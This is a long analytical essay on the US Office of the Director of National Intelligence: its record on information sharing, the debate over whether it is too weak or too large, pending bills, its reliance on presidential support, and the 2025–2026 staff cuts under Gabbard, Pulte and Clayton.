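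The inspector general did see improvements, such as a shared online workspace for analysts, common identity badges and a CIA system for sending sensitive reports from human sources to analysts' desks. The CIA developed that system in 2003, two years before the Director's office opened.

The inspector general's findings are hard to reconcile with the White House's view, 14 months later, that the government had largely overcome the old barriers to sharing. Some of the difference may be real progress, because the Director issued his main directive on access to intelligence between the two assessments, in January 2009. The White House also looked only at counterterrorism, where the pressure to share was greatest, while the inspector general looked at all kinds of intelligence, including the programs that agencies guarded most closely.

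The Congressional Research Service reviewed ODNI's first five years in June 2010. It compared favorable and critical accounts but did not measure the agencies' performance itself, and it noted that nobody had systematically evaluated how ODNI worked internally. Thomas Fingar and Mary Margaret Graham, the first deputy directors for analysis and collection, wrote in April 2010 that routine collaboration had been impossible until ODNI changed the rules on who could see what. A month earlier, ODNI's strategy director, Patrick Neary, had written that the intelligence community "remains fundamentally unreformed". He thought ODNI had inherited a staff suited to helping willing agencies coordinate but unable to integrate unwilling ones.

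Fingar and Neary may both be right. Shared databases and workspaces help analysts who already want to cooperate, and Fingar had seen many such analysts. Neary was more concerned with the agencies that did not want to cooperate.

Supporters of the reform offered a third view in the same review, that agency cultures take years to change and early results should not count for too much. That defense was reasonable in 2010 but is weaker now that the office is more than 20 years old.

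### What did employees report?

In its first year, ODNI began surveying civilian and military employees of every agency in the intelligence community. The first *IC Annual Employee Climate Survey*, conducted between October and December 2005, had 30 questions, many of them adapted from a survey of the whole federal workforce. No survey of this kind had been done before, so there are no comparable figures from before the reform.

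Most employees soon agreed that they needed to cooperate. In the 2007 survey, 84 percent said their mission depended on sharing knowledge and collaborating, up 9 percent from the year before, according to Government Executive's *Intelligence community places premium on collaboration and job satisfaction, survey says* (2008). But in April 2007, The Washington Times quoted a survey summary in which "only a minority" found it easy to work with people outside their own agency. Ronald Sanders, then the intelligence community's personnel chief, admitted to Government Executive that there was a "significant gap" between how much collaboration people needed and how much took place.

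ODNI's own employees were also losing confidence in its leaders. The inspector general reported that between 2006 and 2007, the number of employees satisfied with senior leaders' policies and practices dropped by 13 percent, and the number with a high level of respect for those leaders dropped by 10 percent.

A later survey covered only the staff of the Defense Intelligence Agency (2020). Ninety-one percent of respondents thought their mission depended on collaboration with other agencies. In 2020, 60 percent found such collaboration easy, down from 62 percent in 2019, and 10 percent found it difficult. Three of the agency's five measures of integration had stayed level or fallen, which the agency attributed at least partly to the pandemic.

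The figures of "a minority" in 2007 and 60 percent in 2020 don't show an improvement, because the first covers the whole intelligence community and the second only one of its members. Employees' answers also depend on what they expect. Someone who rarely needs another agency's help may find working with it easier than someone who needs it every day and may notice all the databases they can't open.

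### Looking back after twenty years

The CIA's anniversary issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, published in December 2024, is the richest collection of memories of the reform, but a weak basis for judging whether the reform succeeded. The contributors include no critics of the reform, according to the issue's foreword. Sanders and Michael Richter, who conceived the issue and recruited its contributors, had helped run the joint duty program. The issue contains little about how the reform affected intelligence collection or the smaller agencies.

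Admissions against a contributor's own interest, such as Michael Morell's doubts about the joint duty program he had promoted, deserve more weight than praise. Those who praise the analytic standards or shared databases can at least describe what changed in analysts' daily work, but few readers outside the government can check whether presidents received better intelligence as a result.

Most contributors also focus on the office's early years. The journal's editors asked for more work on how the office had developed over the past decade, and left open whether the reform had achieved its goals and whether its remaining problems could be solved. If press accounts that the CIA withdrew from joint assessments in 2025 are accurate, one of the oldest forms of cooperation between the agencies still depended on the CIA's willingness to take part.

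### How much was the Director's doing?

Many judgments about the reform compare the agencies with how they were in September 2001, but much had already changed by the time the Director's office opened in April 2005.

The USA PATRIOT Act had already eased limits on sharing information between intelligence and criminal investigators in 2001. If an FBI agent could share a case file with an intelligence analyst in 2009, that law may have mattered more than anything the Director did. The National Counterterrorism Center also had a predecessor. The government began merging its terrorist watchlists in response to September 11, going from 13 lists before the attacks to one by 2010.

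The agencies also had more money. Common Dreams' *Another Bush Intelligence Failure* (2009), an opinion piece hostile to President Bush, says the intelligence budget rose from about $30 billion to $45 billion while he was in office. The figures are rough, and part of the increase came before there was a Director. But growth on that scale would have let agencies hire analysts and buy better systems under almost any organizational structure. It could also have made cooperation look easier than it was, because agencies could take on joint work without giving up their own. However, the Congressional Research Service observed that a 50 percent larger budget does not buy 50 percent better analysis in the same year.

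The FBI's record is harder to judge. Its intelligence reforms after the 2004 Act carried out the priorities of the Director of National Intelligence, but they also helped the Bureau keep its role in domestic intelligence, and outsiders can't easily separate the two motives. In 2008 the inspector general still found that old computer systems and frequent turnover among senior FBI managers were hampering the Bureau's work with other agencies.

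The strongest case for the Director is the power to set rules that no agency could impose on the others. The CIA could distribute its own reports more quickly and the FBI could reorganize its own field offices, but neither could decide when the NSA had to let analysts elsewhere know that a report existed. The January 2009 directive on access applied to all of them. The review panel, which was critical of much else, thought the directive had laid the policy groundwork for better searching and sharing, but found that many officers still did not know what data existed or how to get access to it.

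## Was the office too weak, too large or the wrong remedy?

Nobody seems entirely satisfied with the Director's office, but its critics want incompatible things. Two former Directors asked for more power. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, wants to cut the staff by more than half, if not abolish the office. Paul Pillar, Richard Posner and Charles Perrow, who wrote books on intelligence and on why organizations fail, thought reorganization was a poor answer to September 11. James Clapper, who held the post for six and a half years, defends the basic design. These views can be partly tested against what happened after 2005.

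### Too little authority

Zelikow (2004), the 9/11 Commission's executive director, testified to a Senate committee twelve days after the Commission published its report. In *Assessing America's Counterterrorism Capabilities*, he said that if Congress put the new intelligence director in a new agency instead of the White House, the agency would start with no institutional base. He said that without powers at least as strong as the Commission had proposed, it would become a bureaucratic "fifth wheel" and make matters worse.

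Those powers were extensive. The director would receive the money for national intelligence and could hire or dismiss the people running the national agencies, along with the top intelligence officials at Defense, Homeland Security and the FBI. Every agency would follow the director's rules on personnel, security and information technology. But departments would still run their agencies and share authority over them with the director. Zelikow thought authority was already shared, on terms that favored the departments. He did not want a department of intelligence with one official in command of everything.

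Congress chose a new agency and gave its head much less than this, so by Zelikow's argument the reform should have done harm. But he soon became more flexible. On October 23, 2004, with the bill stalled, he urged the former commissioners and their allies in Congress to accept weaker budget powers, expecting later improvements. The message infuriated Senator Susan Collins and Representative Jane Harman, who refused to give way. Looking back in 2012, Zelikow thought the reform had bridged the old divide between foreign and domestic intelligence, and that management of the intelligence community had improved, though less than he had hoped. That is far from a fifth wheel, though he had reason to be generous because he had helped design the reform.

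Mike McConnell complained of the same weakness in April 2007, two months after becoming Director. He told a conference that he lacked direct line authority over any agency except the CIA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities*. The Senate intelligence committee supported several new powers for the Director, some of which became law in 2010. The House committee approved fewer and was disappointed that the Director had not already taken a "more directive role". McConnell partly agreed, saying that the 2004 Act had strengthened the Director's powers but that intelligence leaders had not fully defined them in their guidance to the agencies.

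Dennis Blair had testified against the 2004 bill because he thought it left the Director too weak. Blair (2011), in *Ten Years After 9/11*, asked for changes that would:

- give the Director a comptroller's powers, so that agency heads could no longer take budget requests to the White House budget office or Congress on their own;
- let the Director move national intelligence money between agencies throughout the budget cycle, and bring the military program's money into the national program;
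- require the Director's agreement to appointments at the second and third levels of each agency;
- split the CIA into a clandestine service and an analytical agency, each under a career officer with a fixed term and under the Director's control;
- make the CIA's head get the Director's approval for plans and reports before they went to the White House or Congress, and for significant communications with foreign intelligence services.

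To explain the budget proposals, Blair imagined a Director who puts the CIA in charge of auditing computer networks for the whole intelligence community. The Director would move the other agencies' spending on these audits to the CIA. In practice, he said, agencies had solved shared problems only when Congress supplied extra money.

The proposals for the CIA would have addressed the disputes Blair lost to Leon Panetta. But Blair also wrote that the Director already had most of the authority needed to continue integrating the agencies, and that he had lacked the president's support.

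If weak legal powers were the main problem, Directors should succeed where the law is clear and fail where it is not. Blair's success with the collection system's budget and his defeat over the station chiefs fit that pattern. Tulsi Gabbard's dispute with the CIA does not, because she had a strong legal claim to its material and still had trouble getting it.

Congress has also limited how far Directors can use their budget powers. In 2010 Clapper wanted to submit the national intelligence budget separately from the Defense Department's, but he did not go ahead after House members expressed concern. Congressional subcommittees also stopped his transfers of Defense money, and they would probably have resisted Blair's comptroller too. Blair acknowledged that the plan required the White House budget office and the committees' staffs always to deal through the Director, who has no authority over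 either.

Eoyang and Peritz, in *Fix—Not Nix—The ODNI*, written around 2011 for the think tank Third Way, called the office "impotent and adrift" but did not want to give it control of the agencies. They also opposed abolition, which they thought slow, politically unlikely and a waste of seven years' work. They suggested narrower jobs for the office:

- employing elite analysts who would not have to clear their conclusions with every agency;
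- auditing programs that overlap;
- studying intelligence failures and successes;
- settling disputes between agencies before they reached the White House.

In a 2025 interview with Nagorski, an editor at The Cipher Brief, former CIA counterterrorism chief Bernard Hudson suggested something much like the audits. He wanted the Director to grade the value of the intelligence each agency collects, though he expected this to make the Director unpopular.

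An auditor can work without the power to give orders, as long as agencies have to show it their records. Settling disputes without that power is harder, and Eoyang and Peritz do not explain why an agency would accept a ruling it disliked when it could still appeal to the White House, as Panetta did. They also exaggerate the office's weakness by writing that it has no control of the budgets, since the Director determines the largest one.

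### Too many coordinators

In June 2025 Senator Tom Cotton and four other Republican senators introduced the Intelligence Community Efficiency and Effectiveness Act. Cotton said ODNI's founders had intended a lean organization, but it had become one "where coordinators coordinate with other coordinators" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Chairman Cotton to Introduce Bill to Reform, Improve, and Streamline ODNI*, 2025). A year later he wanted to send ODNI's officers back to their home agencies to do "actual intelligence work", according to Fox News (*Trump moves to slash intelligence office ahead of permanent chief's arrival*).

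This is a serious argument about staff time. An experienced officer who spends two years arranging meetings and collecting status reports is not recruiting agents or analyzing intercepts, and the officer's requests take time from people who are.

The bill would cap the office at 650 full-time staff. The office had about 1,600 in mid-2025, down from a peak of nearly 2,000, according to MeriTalk. The bill would also abolish the National Intelligence Managers, take away the Director's power to transfer personnel, and limit the National Counterterrorism Center to foreign intelligence. The FBI would take over the office's counterintelligence center, and the CIA would take over its counterproliferation work. Moving counterproliferation would again put the CIA in charge of work that involves its rivals, an arrangement the 2004 reformers wanted to end.

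Gabbard's reasons for her August 2025 restructuring overlapped with Cotton's. She called the office bloated and said a smaller one could concentrate on integrating the agencies. She also complained of leaks and the political misuse of intelligence, which a smaller staff would not obviously prevent. MeriTalk reported that her plan moved the core work of three centers, on foreign influence, weapons proliferation and cyber threats, into the office's Mission Integration Directorate and the National Intelligence Council. On this view, much of the waste was inside the office, in separate centers whose work existing units could absorb.

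The office's founders reply that its staff is under 1 percent of the government's intelligence workforce. This is a good answer to concerns about salary costs but a weaker one to Cotton's criticism, because a small staff can still send thousands of other people requests for information.

John Negroponte, the first Director, gave a better reply when he told Nagorski that the office had around 2,000 people and that he remembered it starting at about that size, because Congress had handed it several existing organizations. Benjamin Powell, its former general counsel, recalls that it had about 20 people in a small office when he first heard someone call it a massive bureaucracy. If Negroponte is right, a cap of 650 would shrink the office well below its original size, closer to what some of the reform's designers had wanted. John Lehman, the commissioner who negotiated privately with the Pentagon,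 had proposed a limit of 500.

Some critics would go further than a cap. President Trump called the office "unnecessary and/or too big" in June 2026. Hudson said he had never in his career heard anyone ask what the Director thought about something. He expected closing the office to cause little more than a fight over who would produce the President's Daily Brief. Powell objects that the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines foreign and domestic intelligence, would have to move elsewhere. The CIA and the NSA focus on foreign intelligence and the FBI mainly on domestic intelligence, so each would be an awkward fit. Someone would also have to manage the intelligence community, and giving that role back to the CIA director would revive the problem of one person holding three jobs.

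If Cotton is right, the agencies should have found the office a burden, and a smaller office should coordinate them at least as well. The inspector general's 2008 report supports the first prediction, since agencies complained of duplicate requests and conflicting messages. The second hasn't had a fair test, because the deep cuts began only in 2025, during the CIA's quarrel with Gabbard, and the office has since had an acting Director and a new permanent one. Even the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, accepted in June 2026 that there was room for responsible reductions, but they warned that more large cuts could endanger the office's mission.

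### Where the bills stand

Congress has enacted parts of Cotton's program without passing his bill. In July 2025 the Senate intelligence committee put the bill into its intelligence authorization bill for fiscal year 2026, as the titles in LegiScan's *US SB2342* (2025) show. The defense act of December 2025 then ended the Director's power to transfer personnel, as Cotton wanted. Cotton's own bill was still with the committee in early May 2026, according to LegiList's *Intelligence Community Efficiency and Effectiveness Act of 2025* (2025).

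The defense act was milder than his bill on other points. It let the Director propose the office's size and kept the counterproliferation work on the Director's staff instead of giving it to the CIA.

In May 2026 the Senate committee approved its authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 by 14 votes to 3, according to JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*. Senator Ron Wyden voted against it, objecting that it would end Senate confirmation for the office's general counsel and the directors of its counterterrorism and counterintelligence centers, as Gorge News Center's *Wyden Votes ‘No’ on Flawed 2027 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2026) reports. A president could then fill those posts faster, but senators would lose their best chance to question the candidates in public.

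The House intelligence committee approved its own version in July. That bill would create another coordinator, a chief artificial intelligence officer for the whole intelligence community, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. Both chambers still had to pass a bill and agree on a single text.

### Weak and large at once

An office can be both too weak and too large, and its weakness may partly explain its size. Suppose a Director needs figures from five agencies. With line authority, one official can order the agencies to send them by Friday. Without it, the Director's staff has to draft a request, negotiate the wording with each agency, chase those that do not answer, and reconcile figures in five formats. The agencies receive a stream of paperwork from people who cannot settle anything, and are unlikely to want the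 office to have more power.

The inspector general's 2008 report described an office that was both too weak and too large. Agencies could refuse to collaborate with few consequences, yet they still had to deal with the office's duplicate requests. Eoyang and Peritz found the office impotent and also called it an unnecessary layer of management, and these criticisms are compatible.

Zelikow and Lehman had wanted to avoid this by combining strong powers with a small staff. Later proposals have combined power and size differently.

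| Proposal | The Director's powers | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Lehman's draft, 2004 | Substantial budget powers, exercised from the White House | At most 500 |
| Blair, 2011 | More control over money, senior posts and the CIA | "Strong", with no number |
| Eoyang and Peritz, around 2011 | Auditing, advising and settling disputes, without control of the agencies | No number |
| Cotton's bill, 2025 | Fewer than before, with no power to transfer personnel | At most 650 |

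The office's weakness cannot explain all of its growth. If Negroponte remembers correctly, most of the staff came with the organizations Congress gave him. Blair also kept the same staff limit when he set up an office to analyze large budget decisions, so new work does not always require more people. The DNI's lack of authority probably explains more of the paperwork than of the headcount.

Cotton's plan to cap the office's staff at 650 would reduce the number of requests, which agencies would welcome. But an agency that ignored a staff of 1,600 because the office could not compel it would have no more reason to listen to a smaller staff.

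### The wrong problem

Two days before the 9/11 Commission reported, Pat Roberts, then chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, explained why his committee's report made no recommendations for reform. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Reform* (2004), he told colleagues to "first, do no harm" and to beware of "media-generated momentum". Bush signed the 2004 Act less than five months later. Zelikow denied that the Commission had been hasty, saying that some of its ideas had been under discussion for more than twenty years. The critics still thought the office was the wrong remedy.

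Posner, a federal appeals judge, argued in *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005) that a failure to stop one attack is poor evidence of bad organization. Attackers choose the time, place and method, while defenders have to watch everything and can usually pick out the true warnings only afterwards. He also thought centralization could do harm, because separate agencies with different ways of thinking are less likely to make the same mistake.

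Pillar, the intelligence community's senior analyst for the Middle East before the Iraq war, argued in *Intelligence and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2011) that presidents base their largest decisions mostly on things other than intelligence, so organizing it better would rarely change them. In his view, blaming the agencies' structure reassured the public that someone could fix the problem. Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, argued in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007) that all large organizations eventually fail. He wanted more effort put into shrinking the targets, for example by storing smaller quantities of dangerous chemicals near cities.

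Zelikow's 2004 testimony describes an episode that the unpredictability of attacks does not easily explain. In August 2001 the FBI in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school. None of the FBI's senior managers heard about the case, but George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Tenet made sure that his staff were helping the FBI, but he did not raise the matter with the president or the FBI's leaders because he considered it the FBI's case.

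Tenet, the head of the intelligence community, had the warning, but nobody connected it with the other signs of an attack that summer. Zelikow blames a system in which each agency worked its own cases. But the old law already allowed Tenet to telephone the FBI's director. Coordination failed in this case, but that doesn't establish whether repairing it required a new office.

People also disagree about whether the Commission had chosen its recommendation from the start. According to accounts that Zelikow associates with Pillar and the former CIA official Mark Lowenthal, Zelikow told people at the CIA in January 2003, soon after his appointment, that some sort of national intelligence director was coming. Zelikow says he was describing the political mood. His June 2004 outline, which proposed only a stronger Director of Central Intelligence, supports his account.

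The critics would have expected surprises to continue after the reform, and the attempted bombing on Christmas Day 2009 was one. Pillar could also cite the reports that the CIA withdrew from joint assessments during the conflict with Iran, while the president kept making decisions about the war.

The Christmas Day case complicates Posner's argument, though, because competing agencies are a safeguard only if each does its job, and the two counterterrorism centers that were supposed to catch each other's mistakes both missed the plot.

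Better integration can also produce results. Negroponte told Nagorski that General Stanley McChrystal could combine some 10 to 15 flows of intelligence into one when choosing targets, and that the United States was far better at finding terrorist leaders by 2010 than at the start of the century. This is evidence against the idea that organization hardly matters, but it is weaker evidence for the value of the Director's office, because McChrystal was a military commander who could give orders.

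### The case for persuasion

Clapper thinks the intelligence community needs a full-time advocate for cooperation, and compares the agencies to an orchestra whose members have different abilities. Without a coordinator, he expects them to slip back into competition, which he considers healthy only up to a point before it becomes wasteful. Before his confirmation in 2010, he told senators that he did not plan to recommend any "dramatic change" to the system.

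In 2004 the Defense Department argued that commanders must control the intelligence they need to win wars. Other departments can make a similar argument, since the FBI needs intelligence for its investigations and the Treasury needs it for sanctions. Eoyang and Peritz warn that a single intelligence department would cut agencies off from the missions they serve, and that the other departments would then rebuild their own capabilities. Giving one official full command could therefore make the intelligence agencies better organized but less useful to other departments, and create new agencies that compete with them.

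Blair's experience with the Defense agencies supports this. He found that they served civilian officials very well while still answering to the secretary of defense. He gave two reasons, neither of which depended on a Director's orders. Modern security problems mix military, diplomatic and economic questions, so the agencies could not separate their customers' needs. Most of their leaders had also held several joint assignments and knew what other users wanted.

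But departmental control can favor defense over the civilian side of government. Zelikow's very rough guess was that at least 85 percent of the intelligence effort served defense purposes during the Cold War and at least 75 percent still did in 2012. He offered the figures to prompt better estimates, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan would have kept the share high under any arrangement. If he is roughly right, though, the civilian share grew only slowly after the Soviet Union collapsed. Zelikow also used the orchestra comparison, less kindly than Clapper. He called officials "musicians who just didn't want to play" when they said the National Counterterrorism Center's planning was too operational.

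Persuasion should work when agencies want the same result or when delay hurts both sides, and fail when one agency would have to give up something it already has. Most of the known cases fit this pattern. Agencies accepted common analytic standards, and McConnell and the secretary of defense agreed on rules for buying shared systems. The CIA kept its station chiefs and dropped out of the joint course for new analysts.

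Defenders of persuasion would also expect cooperation to become a habit, but the evidence for that is weaker. The CIA's quarrel with Gabbard reportedly disrupted even the agency's work on joint assessments.

Besides persuasion, Clapper relied on the Director's power over the national intelligence budget. He had also seen many of these negotiations from the other side in his earlier job as the Pentagon's intelligence chief. A Director without that background might achieve much less with the same legal powers.

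## How much does the office depend on the president?

James Clapper knew the agencies well enough to bargain with them. Agencies also give way when they expect the president to side with the Director. Hayden and colleagues describe this as informal authority, influence that comes from closeness to the president and personal relations rather than from law. It can make up for weak legal powers, but a president can withdraw it at any time. President Trump has gone further, and the Director's office has lost nearly half its staff under him.

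### How informal authority works

President Bush wanted Mike McConnell, the second Director, in the Oval Office every time a briefer delivered the President's Daily Brief in person. When McConnell said he didn't need that kind of exposure, Bush answered that if McConnell was "the first person in my office and the last person to leave", others would notice and respond to him accordingly.

An agency head who dislikes a request from the Director has reason to refuse only if the dispute will never reach the president or the president will back the agency. A Director who sees the president every morning can raise the matter the next day, so the agency head has to guess how the president would rule. If the Director seems likely to win, the agency head may as well comply at once, and the president never hears about the disagreement. Informal authority is therefore hard to measure, because when it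 works there is often no dispute to record.

A public defeat weakens the director. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026), written by two former officials, argues that Dennis Blair lost most of the political capital his two predecessors had built up when he lost a dispute with the CIA over station chiefs, because everyone in Washington noticed. Blair's predecessor, Mike McConnell, had failed to win the same point in 2008, but much less publicly.

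Staying close to the president also takes time. Hayden and colleagues write that advising the president and leading the intelligence community can feel like two full-time jobs, and that either can crowd out the other. Reformers had made the same complaint about the old Director of Central Intelligence. Bush was in effect asking McConnell to spend some of his limited time on briefings so that agencies would take him more seriously.

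### What presidential support achieved under Bush

Hayden and colleagues recall "significant dysfunction" in the office's first years, as department heads, the CIA director and the DNI competed for influence. Relations improved later in Bush's second term, although the 2004 Act had not changed. Robert Gates, who had once run the intelligence community, became secretary of defense, and Hayden moved from the DNI's office to the CIA. Both already knew Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, and all four understood how the agencies worked.

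Hayden and colleagues credit the administration's informal support with helping to establish civilian joint duty, revise the law on electronic surveillance, and increase the attention to cybersecurity that eventually led to US Cyber Command. The team they praise included one of them and worked closely with another. Support for joint duty had limits, since the White House told the DNI's staff to settle the main dispute with the departments themselves.

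The revision of Executive Order 12333 is a clearer case. Officials below the top level were resisting it. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board persuaded Bush that the revision mattered, so he called a National Security Council meeting and bluntly told the members that he wanted it done promptly. The resistance faded, and he signed the revised order in July 2008. The officials who had been stalling could no longer count on their bosses to protect them, because their bosses had now heard directly from the president what he wanted.

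Bush's intervention also turned some of McConnell's temporary influence into written rules that outlasted the administration. Blair inherited those rules but lacked a comparable relationship with the president, and he lost the argument over station chiefs despite having the rules.

### A president who doubts the office

Trump appointed Tulsi Gabbard as DNI without deciding whether to keep the post. According to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025), the two had been discussing since the transition whether to shut down ODNI. Gabbard told him she didn't mind being the last Director, though her own review concluded that the office still had an important role. Agency heads who knew about these talks had reason to doubt that the president would defend the office in a dispute.

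After Gabbard announced her resignation in May 2026, Trump chose Bill Pulte, a federal housing regulator with no national security experience, to replace her temporarily. Trump publicly told him to carry out the "immediate and needed downsizing of the office". Pulte announced five rounds of cuts in 40 days.

Pulte had the president's backing for the cuts, but Trump relied on the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, for advice on intelligence. In July the two men argued heatedly over how much to black out of documents about foreign interference in the 2020 election that the White House planned to release. Pulte wanted to publish more. He backed down and began deferring to Ratcliffe, according to four people who spoke to CNN (Lillis, Holmes and colleagues, 2026, *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil*). Closeness to the president helps a Director only if the president prefers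 the Director's advice on the matter in dispute.

Ratcliffe had also recommended Jay Clayton, Pulte's permanent successor. The Senate confirmed Clayton by 51 votes to 47 on July 28, and he took office in August. He had handled some intelligence matters as the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan, but he began with less intelligence experience than Ratcliffe, the CIA director, to whom he partly owed his job.

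### How many people left?

The exact size of the office is classified, and published figures differ because they start from different totals, cover different dates or count different things. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*, citing data the administration gave Congress, puts the staff at about 2,000 in January 2025 and about 1,300 when Gabbard left. 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* gives a starting figure of nearly 1,850.

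In 2025 Gabbard announced a cut of "over 40%", and an ODNI fact sheet put it at nearly 50 percent. But Defense One (2025) calculated from the staff counts that the reduction for the year would be about 35 percent. A drop from 2,000 people to 1,300 is a 35 percent cut, while a drop from 1,850 to 1,300 is a cut of about 30 percent.

The official percentages may include eliminated positions whose holders stayed on. According to a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, the office labeled some employees "excess to need" instead of firing them after Gabbard eliminated their jobs. Some left later, and managers told others in 2026 to look for work elsewhere.

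Pulte's figures are harder to check. His first round, within days of his arrival, removed 51 people. About a week before Clayton's confirmation, data given to Congress showed about 200 departures since June 1, some of them under Gabbard, whose last day was June 19. On July 28 Pulte claimed that his rounds had removed about 30 percent of the staff. If he was counting from 1,300, that would be about 390 people, nearly twice the number reported to Congress. The last two rounds came after that report, so his claim is possible, but CNN could not confirm it. A spokeswoman for Senator Mark Warner, the Senate intelligence committee's senior Democrat, said Pulte had refused to give the committee the information it needed to check.

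| Date | Staff | How firm is the figure? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 2,000 | The Spokesman-Review and Defense One roughly agree; 6abc gives nearly 1,850 |
| August 2025 | About 1,500 | Defense One's count before the second part of Gabbard's cuts |
| Mid-June 2026 | About 1,300 | The Spokesman-Review's figure for Gabbard's departure |
| Late July 2026, before Pulte's last two rounds | About 1,100 | A rough estimate from the 200 departures; congressional aides said "little more than half" of 2,000 |
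| July 28, 2026 | Perhaps 900 | Depends on Pulte's unverified claim and on the total he started from |

### The centers and the council

Gabbard's restructuring moved the core work of the foreign influence, cyber and counterproliferation centers into the Mission Integration Directorate and the National Intelligence Council. In its fact sheet, ODNI estimated that scaling back the three centers would save about $46 million a year, a small part of the $700 million in savings it promised overall.

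Then Pulte cut the organizations that had taken over the centers' work. Curlee and Feinberg say he fired the head of Mission Integration and dismissed at least 21 of the council's career staff. The Spokesman-Review reports about 20 departures, including people who chose to leave. The departing staff included the senior officers who oversaw analysis of Russia, China and Europe. The administration also put the council's top official on leave.

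At Clayton's confirmation hearing, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand urged him to restore the three centers. MeriTalk reports that he would not commit to this but promised to consider whether their work needed more resources or coordination.

The National Counterterrorism Center, the largest part of the office, had more than 1,000 staff at its peak, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It lost few people in June and July, so Pulte's cuts fell mainly on the rest of the office, which coordinates everything other than counterterrorism. Curlee and Feinberg cite a Politico report that Pulte had also asked for a list of roughly 300 people at the center whom he might remove.

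### Why borrowed staff are easy to remove

Many of the office's staff are detailees, on loan from other agencies. They keep their jobs at those agencies, so the head of the office can send them back without firing anyone. In Pulte's first round of cuts, 45 people returned to their agencies and six lost their jobs, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*.

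Few people have a strong reason to resist cuts that return detailees to their home agencies. The detailees keep their salaries, and the agencies get back experienced people. Members of Congress can't easily complain that the government has lost an expert who now works at the CIA. But the government saves little by moving people between agencies, so counting returned detailees as "firings" exaggerates both the savings and the job losses.

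When an officer on loan is sent home, the coordinator loses someone who knows the home agency's files and contacts and who is much harder to replace than to send back. The Director can end a loan with a single order, but a new one requires a willing officer and, now that the Director can no longer transfer staff, an agency willing to release that officer. Lillis and colleagues report that officers once wanted to work at ODNI but now avoid it, which makes it hard to fill even the posts the administration wants to keep.

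Permanent employees can also lose their positions, as those labeled "excess to need" did. But some of them stayed for months afterward, whereas Pulte sent 45 detailees home within days of taking over.

The same arrangement makes some of the damage reversible. In November 2026 NBC News reported that Clayton, whom Trump had put in charge of a federal AI task force the month before, was trying to undo some of the staff cuts. According to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026), he was asking some former staff to return and had so far concentrated on detailees. Because detailees still work for the intelligence agencies, he does not have to recruit them from outside the government, but he does have to persuade them that the office will last long enough to make the move worthwhile.

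Clayton has done more than restore the office's earlier role. The Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*, relaying a New York Times report, says he wanted to return the office to "traditional" functions such as coordinating the agencies. He removed a team that Gabbard had set up to declassify old files, fired several officials and restricted executives' travel. He also stopped plans for a firing range and for a private dining room in the office of the official who oversees the president's daily briefing.

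### Did the cuts restore the original office?

ODNI's *ICYMI* (2025) collects favorable reactions to Gabbard's plan to cut the office. Senator Tom Cotton calls the plan an important step toward the office's original size and mission. Senator James Lankford said that Congress had created the office to oversee the intelligence community, "not grow into its own bureaucracy". Gabbard said the office had more than doubled in size and was getting in the way of its own mission.

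Hayden and colleagues' figures partly support this. The office inherited about 1,000 people, including some 500 who had helped the old Director of Central Intelligence manage the intelligence community. Congress let it hire 500 more, bringing it to about 1,500 in its first few years. John Negroponte later recalled that the office started with about 2,000 people, but the earlier figures are probably more reliable, since he co-wrote the essay they come from. By January 2025 the office had roughly twice the staff it had inherited, but only about a third more than Congress originally planned. Gabbard had already cut it below that planned size when Pulte arrived.

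Even some critics agreed that the office had grown too big. Mike Casey, who once led its counterintelligence center and had earlier been the Democratic staff director of the Senate intelligence committee, told CNN that some parts had, but complained that officials "haven't really rethought the things it does, they've just fired people." He mentioned dull but useful jobs that someone still has to do however small the office becomes, such as setting security standards for classified rooms so that people from different agencies can work in the same building.

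Warner and Representative Jim Himes objected to the cuts in a June 22 letter to Pulte, saying that large structural changes were inappropriate for anyone serving in an acting capacity, especially without consulting Congress. The Senate had not confirmed Pulte for the job, and his successor would have to run the office he left behind. Some Republican staff on the Senate intelligence committee had shared the concern about his inexperience but later told CNN they were pleased with his work.

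Curlee and Feinberg worry that a Director who wants to please the president can do a lot of harm with the office, even though they think its effect on intelligence was modest at best. In May 2025, they write, Gabbard's chief of staff pressed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council to reconsider an assessment that undercut the administration's case in court. The assessment had found that the Venezuelan government had not directed a gang's entry into the United States. He refused, and Gabbard removed him. Curlee says the administration fired her from the National Security Council staff in 2025 for being transgender, so she has a personal reason to distrust it.

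Their example shows a problem with relying on informal authority. The 2004 Act requires the Director to provide intelligence "independent of political considerations", but a Director whose influence depends on the president's favor has a reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions. Bush's advice to McConnell strengthened the Director in dealings with the agencies but did not help the Director stand up to the president.

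### Did coordination suffer?

There is evidence that coordination worsened during these cuts, but less evidence that the cuts caused it. The fullest account is a Reuters report from early November 2026, published in The Straits Times as *'Little lily pads'*, which relies on eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter. Two people said the National Intelligence Council had slowed its production of joint assessments, which ODNI disputes. But the CIA had withdrawn from that work in 2025, before Pulte removed any of the council's staff. Reuters' sources say the CIA's quarrel with ODNI began with Gabbard's decision to revoke the security clearances of current and former intelligence officials.

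Late in 2025 the FBI also stopped sharing some intelligence with the National Counterterrorism Center for several weeks. The center's head, Joe Kent, and his staff had tried to investigate the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk. FBI leaders thought this exceeded the center's authority, so a shortage of staff does not explain the dispute.

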